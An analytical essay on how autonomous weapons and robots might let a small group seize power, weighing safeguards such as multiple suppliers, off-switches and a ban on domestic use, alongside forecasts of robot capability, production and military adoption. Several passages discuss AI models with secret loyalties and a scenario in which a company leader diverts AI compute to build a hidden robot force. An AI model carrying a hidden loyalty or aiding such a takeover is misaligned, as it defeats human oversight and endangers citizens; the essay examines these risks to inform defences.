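Splitting the army's machines among several suppliers can raise the risk of a coup if a small share of the machines is enough to carry one out. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10 per cent chance of being disloyal. With one supplier, the risk is 10 per cent. With four suppliers of equal size, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 34 per cent, and that is also the risk of a coup if a quarter of the machines could seize power while the rest stood idle. If a coup needed more than half of the machines, at least three suppliers would have to be disloyal and work together, so the risk would be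 at most about 0.4 per cent. Using several suppliers therefore helps most if the other companies' machines, or at least human soldiers, would resist.

Having several suppliers offers less protection against a flawed command structure, because a government can ask all of them for the same obedience. Forethought hoped that contracts would help, since a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. Events in 2026 suggest that it can put a lot of pressure on suppliers. In January, Hegseth ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to Liang, the Pentagon then took unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

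The June memorandum generalised that position. The White House wants models from multiple vendors, which is good protection against a secret loyalty. But according to the summary introducing Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. There is a reasonable case for this policy, because a company that can veto military operations has a power nobody elected it to hold. The policy also means that a supplier that objected to an order would probably lose the contract to one that didn't.

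### Off-switches

Forethought proposes giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that humans control, hard-coded so that it doesn't depend on what the AI has learned. A plotter would then have to win over, deceive or cut off everyone who can use the switch, though he wouldn't need any more people to run the weapons.

If any one of five people could stop the machines, and each had a 50 per cent chance of doing so in time, all five would fail to stop a coup about 3 per cent of the time. But each could also stop the army by mistake or for a foreign bribe. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing that in a given year, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 5 per cent a year. Armies will therefore want few people to be able to stop the machines, and a head of state will want to choose those people.

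A remote switch also conflicts with the supervision milestone. A machine that keeps working while an enemy jams its radio can't receive a radio order to stop. Designers could make it shut down unless it regularly received permission to continue, but then an enemy could stop it by jamming. An army at war would probably prefer the machine that keeps working.

Who holds the switch also matters. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the June memorandum calls for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval. Such contracts would prevent a company from switching off the army, a dangerous power in a plotter's hands, but would also remove a holder whom the government did not appoint. The Senate committee's text would require autonomous weapons to have a way to intervene or shut them down, and a fail-safe for manual control. That is close to what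 Forethought wants, but a switch held only by the operator's own commander would not stop a coup that the commander had ordered.

### A bar on domestic use

Forethought's most ambitious proposal, which it calls more speculative, would bar fully autonomous weapons from ever firing on a country's own citizens. The weapons could be used abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers would be allowed to deal with an insurrection.

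In the model, a ban that kept machines from firing weapons and from filling any other post would set the machine share to zero and return the circle to 510 people. No other safeguard has as large an effect. A ban on firing alone would do less, because machines could still watch streets, block roads and frighten people who didn't know about the rule.

The exceptions are a weakness because a ruler could claim that protesters were foreign agents, and a machine would have trouble checking. Forethought accepts that the rule could have dangerous edge cases and wants many independent teams to look for them before deployment. The ban would also have to cover police robots and any general-purpose robots that could quickly take on the same work. The country would have to keep enough human soldiers to operate at home without the machines, which gets harder to justify to taxpayers as the machines improve.

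American lawmakers have so far proposed something much narrower. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would stop the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it. The surveillance clause would protect people's privacy and might make it harder for a group seizing power to find its opponents, but it would not stop the group from using armed machines to guard a ministry.

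### The rules so far concern human judgement

Most existing and proposed rules address a different danger, that a machine will kill without adequate human control. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which the White House wants updated, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to report any waiver of this directive, along with its reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. This gives legislators some warning if the Pentagon reports promptly and the legislators read the reports.

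Pentagon policy has since moved towards more autonomy. A January 2026 memo apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), although the directive itself remained in force. In April, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that describes future systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also quotes an official saying that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing present systems, so both statements may be true.

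The Senate committee's bill would define more precisely what human judgement requires, including supervision, monitoring data and records of how a weapon chose its targets. It draws on several proposals, including Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The records could help investigators after a failed coup, and fear of investigation might discourage some officers from joining one.

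The House version leaves more to the Pentagon but would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its bill 219 to 206 in July 2026 and that a Senate vote to open debate failed.

Even the strictest of these texts would do little to stop a plotter from relying on fewer trusted people. A rule that a human must decide is satisfied when one person decides, and that person could be the plotter who commands the machines. To prevent a coup, the law would have to require a decision by several people who did not all owe their positions to the same leader.

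International talks have also focused on war. In November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Red Cross said that 163 states had called for negotiations (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026), and the convention's parties decide by consensus.

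Even a binding treaty might not apply to a coup. The convention covers civil wars as well as wars between states, but it excludes riots and other internal disturbances unless a new protocol provides otherwise. It might therefore not cover machines that surrounded a parliament without starting a war.

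## How soon could machines replace trusted soldiers?

Diplomats have given themselves two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons. Whether that is soon enough depends on when machines could replace trusted soldiers. For that to happen, engineers have to build machines that can do the work, factories have to make enough of them, and an army or police force has to put them into service. These steps can overlap but proceed at different speeds, and people who seem to disagree about dates are often talking about different steps.

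### When will machines have the abilities?

Nobody seems to have published a forecast for a robot that can arrest and guard a person. The closest forecasts are about physical work in general, and their definitions vary a lot.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when there will be "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep growing even if every human died. Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

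Plotters would need far less than self-sufficient AI, because they could leave mining and chipmaking to people who know nothing about the plot. Machines might therefore replace soldiers long before AI could do without humans. But replacing soldiers is harder in one respect. The robots would have to be able to restrain frightened people without hurting them, while self-sufficient AI only has to work in a world with no people left.

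The think tank RethinkX is also optimistic. In *The disruption of labour by humanoid robots*, it expects humanoids to do virtually anything a person can by the 2040s. Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built Roomba vacuum cleaners and several kinds of factory robot, is much more sceptical. He wrote in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that investors had told him humanoids would take most human jobs within two years. He thinks it will be more than ten years before anyone makes a profit from a humanoid with even minimal dexterity.

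| Forecaster | What machines would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Run and expand the industry that AI depends on, without any people | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee | The same | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years |
| RethinkX | Virtually anything a human can do | By the 2040s |
| Brooks | Earn a profit as a humanoid with minimal dexterity | More than 10 years after September 2025 |

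Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what limits today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects the software. If she is right, a better model could make tens of thousands of existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, especially the hands, and that they cost too much to power and repair. For example, a robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor.

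Poor durability might still be good enough for plotters. Lee concedes that if AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could keep repairing or replacing ones that broke down weekly. If 1,000 robots each ran for a week on average before failing, about 75 would fail during a thirteen-hour coup, which the plotters could probably tolerate. Over the next month they would need about 4,300 repairs, so poor durability would be a much bigger problem after the coup than during it.

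### Brooks's objection about touch

Brooks disputes the common view that, because machine learning has transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, a robot could learn to use its hands from enough video of humans using theirs. He argues that all three successes depended on engineers' earlier work on what to feed the learning system. Speech recognition, for example, starts from methods that telephone engineers developed to compress a voice while keeping it intelligible. People have long known how to record words and pictures but have no comparable way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back.

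Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles and takes about four times as long, even though she can still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, yet the robot makers Tesla and Figure plan to train their humanoids on video.

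This objection is narrower than the essay's title suggests. When a reader proposed infrared, ultrasound and other sensors, Brooks answered that he was arguing only against learning from nothing but ordinary cameras. He praises a group at MIT that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove and records the hand's touch sensor readings as the person works. A company could meet his objection by collecting data like this, although he would still expect years of research before a useful product. Another reader pointed out that sceptics once said language models would fail without experience of the things words refer to, but the models became fluent without it.

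Brooks has a stake in the argument, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors. But his prediction has held up so far. A profitable humanoid might appear first somewhere like the Chinese factory where humanoids load metal parts, and those robots have apparently done very little work.

A robot that watches a street barely needs a sense of touch, but one that restrains a prisoner has to feel how hard it is gripping him. It also has to stay upright. Today's humanoid robots put a lot of energy into their legs when they start to lose their balance, and if they fall anyway, their metal limbs can hit people nearby. Brooks calculates that a robot twice the size needs eight times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size humanoid when it is walking, but a robot making an arrest would have to come closer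 than that.

A reader who apparently works for the robot maker Agility Robotics replied that 24 months was a conservative estimate for an industrial humanoid safe enough to work beside people. Brooks told the reader not to expect one that soon. The deadline falls in autumn 2027, so evidence should settle this disagreement soon.

### Will fast progress in software carry over to bodies?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on old mathematical problems, and that researchers at leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Mathematics and programming suit machine learning because there is a huge written record to learn from, a computer can check many of the answers in seconds, and a company can copy a better model everywhere at once. Physical work has only some of these advantages.

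Training data is the most obvious gap. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, describes the usual training method, in which people steer a robot through a short activity hundreds of times and a neural network learns to imitate them. Robots at work could collect far more data. If 50,000 humanoids each worked ten hours a day, they would record 500,000 hours a day, about as much as Waymo's published driving dataset. But the robots may need that data to become useful, and companies won't put 50,000 of them to work before then.

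More data also doesn't guarantee steady improvement. Steckler reports that researchers describe a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one problem creates others. When engineers trained self-driving vehicles on crash data, the vehicles learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often.

Robots can do some of their practice in simulation, where engineers can run thousands of virtual copies at once, faster than real time. Many legged robots now learn to walk this way. Simulation works best for stiff bodies on firm ground. It is worse at modelling friction, soft materials and fingers, so a struggling human, who is soft, strong and deliberately unpredictable, is hard to simulate. Practising on real volunteers would be slow and would injure them.

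A large company could do physical testing fairly quickly by running many robots at once. To pass the earlier test for guarding a prisoner, a robot must fail no more than about once in 6,800 hours. To be 95 per cent confident of that, engineers would need to observe about 20,000 hours of operation without a failure. That would take three months with ten robots, or nine days with a hundred. But the count starts again whenever engineers change the design, and a month of quiet guarding doesn't show what happens when a prisoner attacks the robot.

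Reliability in one job doesn't carry over to others. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, many industrial customers want 99.99 per cent reliability. Melonie Wise, a robotics executive, says in the article that Agility has reached that level in some specific applications but not in general-purpose work.

Better AI will probably help most where the hardware is already good enough, such as directing many drones at once or moving a four-legged robot through a building. It will help less with touch and with parts that wear out. If so, machines should reach the supervision milestone well before the detention milestone, and there could be years in which they can control the streets but still need people to make arrests.

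### How many robots could factories make?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Another research firm counted 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about 51,000 a year. Denain and Rivière warn against projecting the growth trend forward, because it starts from so few robots.

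They then suppose that robots become good enough to cause a huge jump in demand at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, though Western companies can convert a car plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if every reducer the world now makes went into humanoids, factories could build only about 500,000 robots a year. The table shows what Denain and Rivière think yearly output could be by the end of 2030.

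| Machine | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Plausible if much goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million a year | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Denain and Rivière counted the parts, so their estimate is a better guide to the next few years than the far higher one in Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. Todd calculates that if car factories switched to 80-kilogram robots and kept half of their capacity by weight, they could make nearly a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. But car plants don't make reducers, and Todd acknowledges that a particular part could become the bottleneck.

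Either total is far more than a coup would need. The world now makes about 1,000 humanoids a week, enough to fill every post in the worked example. Factories could already supply enough robots if the robots could do the work and the plotters controlled them. Total output matters much more for holding power than for seizing it. The 400,000 robots that might replace a million strikers would take humanoid factories nearly eight years to build at the present rate, but only two or three months at the rate that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable by the end of 2030.

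### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the factories. Davidson and Hadshar drop that assumption in *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories would build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar think that with today's physical technology, the number of these machines could double about once a year. Eventually, very small machines that assemble materials with atomic precision might copy themselves in weeks or days.

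Binder also estimates, using standard data on American industry, that a fully automated economy would double in size roughly every year. A set of mines, power stations and factories doubles every year if it can produce its own equivalent in that time and nobody has to wait for new workers to grow up.

Ten doublings would turn 1,000 robots into about a million, which would take ten years at one doubling a year or ten weeks at one a week. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill) discusses the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would set. Yearly doubling has some support in present-day industry, but weekly doubling depends on technology that nobody has built.

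Lee's doubts apply to the yearly figure too. He asks Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers knew was never written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that an intelligent enough system could relearn the rest by trial and error. A robot economy would have to fill thousands of such gaps in knowledge before it could double without people. But an economy that still needed people at a few mines would be enough for most plotters.

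### What would a robot cost to run?

Forethought's figure of about $18 an hour for a humanoid robot is consistent with Todd's inputs. A $100,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about $3.80 an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year adds nearly as much, and electricity adds three cents. The AI could cost up to $10 an hour, more than the other costs combined.

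Todd expects the AI's cost to become negligible within six years, because algorithms get about three times as efficient every year. He bases his forecast of the robot's price on solar power, where each doubling of production cut costs by about 20 per cent. At that rate, ten doublings would reduce a robot's price to about $10,000 and its running cost to about 80 cents an hour.

Brooks doubts that machines will fall in price as electronics have. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that physical systems might become four times cheaper at best, because they still have to lift real loads. But even a $25,000 robot costs about $1.90 an hour to run by Todd's calculation, far below wages in a rich country. Todd's result depends much less on the robot's price than on the assumption that it works day and night for three years, which no humanoid is known to have done.

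Other forecasts differ mostly in how soon costs will fall. The investment bank William Blair expects robot labour to cost less than $10 an hour by the early 2030s, and RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* predicts less than $1 before 2035. Both forecasts are aimed at readers who hope to profit from robots. The trade publication The Robot Report is less optimistic, reporting that one leading developer puts the current cost at several hundred thousand dollars per robot and that specialised machines still sort parcels faster than the best humanoids.

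These costs would hardly matter to plotters. At $100,000 each, 1,000 robots cost $100 million, which a large company or a government could easily pay. Running costs matter only because they affect how many robots ordinary businesses buy.

### How long do armies take to field new machines?

An army can own capable machines for years before it uses them well. In a Carnegie Endowment study, Steckler identifies eight kinds of obstacles in the US military: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial weakness, testing, integration into units, and the need for human decisions.

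In 2023 the Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against Russian jamming. The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, took even longer. The Navy awarded a contract in 2012 and flew it a year later, but didn't clear it for operations until 2019. In 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

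Some projects go much faster. In summer 2025, a small American company won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, and the military was using it in combat within a year. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that his side stops using a system if something goes wrong with it. That approach suits a drone that costs a few hundred dollars but would be reckless with a machine that guards prisoners.

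Militaries don't always use the machines they receive, either. The US Army spent more than a decade pairing its Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but some units left the drones behind when they went to war. In 2024, a warship captain fighting Yemen's Houthis put off installing an AI software update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat. This distrust is useful to anyone who fears a coup, because soldiers who don't trust a machine keep people in the posts it could have filled.

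Steckler thinks a total war with a country like China would quickly remove most political and bureaucratic obstacles, and cultural ones a little later. It wouldn't create the missing factories or replace Chinese batteries and chips. Armies would probably buy huge numbers of cheap drones with human pilots and far fewer large autonomous machines. That mix would do little to help a small group seize power, because each cheap drone would still need a crew.

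War would also weaken some of the checks that might catch a plot. Even in peacetime, the Pentagon decided in May 2025 to cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent. Steckler worries that soldiers will receive equipment that fails, but a smaller office will presumably also find it harder to discover a secret loyalty.

His evidence comes from one military in an established democracy. An authoritarian ruler faces fewer budget hearings and can order his police to accept new machines. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes would have an advantage in an industrial explosion. If these regimes do, machines might replace trusted soldiers first in countries where one person already holds most of the power and soldiers' ability to refuse orders is one of the few checks left.

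### Could AI build a force quickly and in secret?

A group that built its own machines wouldn't have to wait for an army to field any. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Davidson called this "self-built hard power", meaning armed forces and economic strength that a group creates for itself and uses to overthrow the government.

In this argument, an AI company automates its own research, leaving few employees who could notice a hidden project. Its leader diverts some of the company's computing power to AI systems that design weapons much better than the army's. Davidson estimates that 1 per cent of the company's computing power could do the work of a million very able people. Robots make the weapons in factories with almost no human workers, and a force armed with them acts before the state understands what is happening.

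If each of these five steps had an independent 70 per cent chance of working, the chance of all five working would be about 17 per cent. The real chances are linked, because AI that could design superior weapons would probably be good at running factories too. The plan's chance of success is therefore higher than 17 per cent if AI is extremely capable, and close to zero if it isn't.

The factory could be the size of a large warehouse. Denain and Rivière cite Agility's plant in the United States, which covers 70,000 square feet and makes at most 500 humanoids a year, with a target of 10,000. Allowing for some exaggeration in the target, they assume about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. At that density, making 10,000 a year would take about 110,000 square feet. It would also use about 2 per cent of the world's output of the scarcest reducers.

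People are harder to hide. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its plant. If each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, as before, a secret shared by all 500 would almost certainly leak, while one shared by only 25 would have about a 22 per cent chance of leaking. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed around 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. But a wartime government protected that project, and Soviet spies still found out about it.

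Plotters would also have to arm their robots in secret. A robot maker has a lawful reason to order motors and gears, but would have trouble explaining an order for ammunition. A secret force also could not test its machines against a real enemy, so it would have to rely on simulation to prepare for a battle it had only one chance to win. The Switchblade drone came from an experienced arms maker and still underperformed in Ukraine, partly because its early testing had not prepared it for heavy jamming.

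Davidson's historical examples don't remove these doubts. He mentions the English longbow at Agincourt, the atomic bomb and the British Empire's industrial lead. In each case, a state with many thousands of people used a new technology against other states. Davidson acknowledges that quickly developing new weapons inside one country and then overthrowing its government would be unprecedented.

The secret version of the plan can therefore succeed only if the factories run themselves, the weapons work the first time, and the government misses the signs for a year or more. Selling robots openly to businesses and the army would avoid most of these problems, and the group would have to hide only the robots' loyalty.

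### A slow, a middle and a fast scenario

These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. Each starts from an assumed year when machines can do everything a trusted soldier does, including detaining people. It then adds the time needed to build tens of thousands of them and for an army or police force to put them into most of its units.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines have all the abilities | 2050 | 2037 | 2029 |
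| Time to make enough | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Time to field them | 10 years | 6 years | 1 year |
| Machines could replace trusted soldiers | 2062 | 2044 | 2031 |

The slow scenario assumes that Brooks is right about touch and Lee is right about bodies. In this scenario, robots learn each new job separately, their hands wear out, and specialised machines stay cheaper for most work. Armies treat the few capable humanoids as the US Army treated its Shadow drones. One sign of it would be research laboratories and theme parks still buying most humanoids in 2030. Another would be drone crews having shrunk little despite years of better software.

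In the middle scenario, companies learn to record touch and gradually collect enough data from robots at work. Humanoids start to become profitable in ordinary factories in the early 2030s, and the ability to detain people comes last. Fielding the machines takes about as long as it did for the Fire Scout. For several years, the state's machines would do everything except detain people. In the earlier example, that meant a trusted circle of 105 people rather than 15. Signs of this scenario would be repeat orders from factories that hadn't rebuilt their workplaces around the robots, and police forces that used machines for patrols but never for arrests.

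The fast scenario assumes Cotra is right that software is what limits today's robots. Automated research produces control models that work in almost any robot body, companies convert car plants to make robots within months, and a war or an unconstrained ruler removes the usual delays. These changes would have to happen almost at once. In this scenario, independent tests would show robots mastering unfamiliar jobs within hours, in buildings where people were trying to stop them. Makers of reducers would be expanding tenfold before orders arrived, and governments would be waiving tests for machines meant for use at home.

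The middle scenario fits the present evidence best, but its dates could easily be wrong by ten years. If war cut the time to field machines from six years to one, the date would move from 2044 to 2039. Halving the time it takes to make the robots would save only six months.

The scenarios should begin to diverge before the end of the decade. The number of hours humanoids spend on paid work each year and how often a person has to step in are better measures than shipments.
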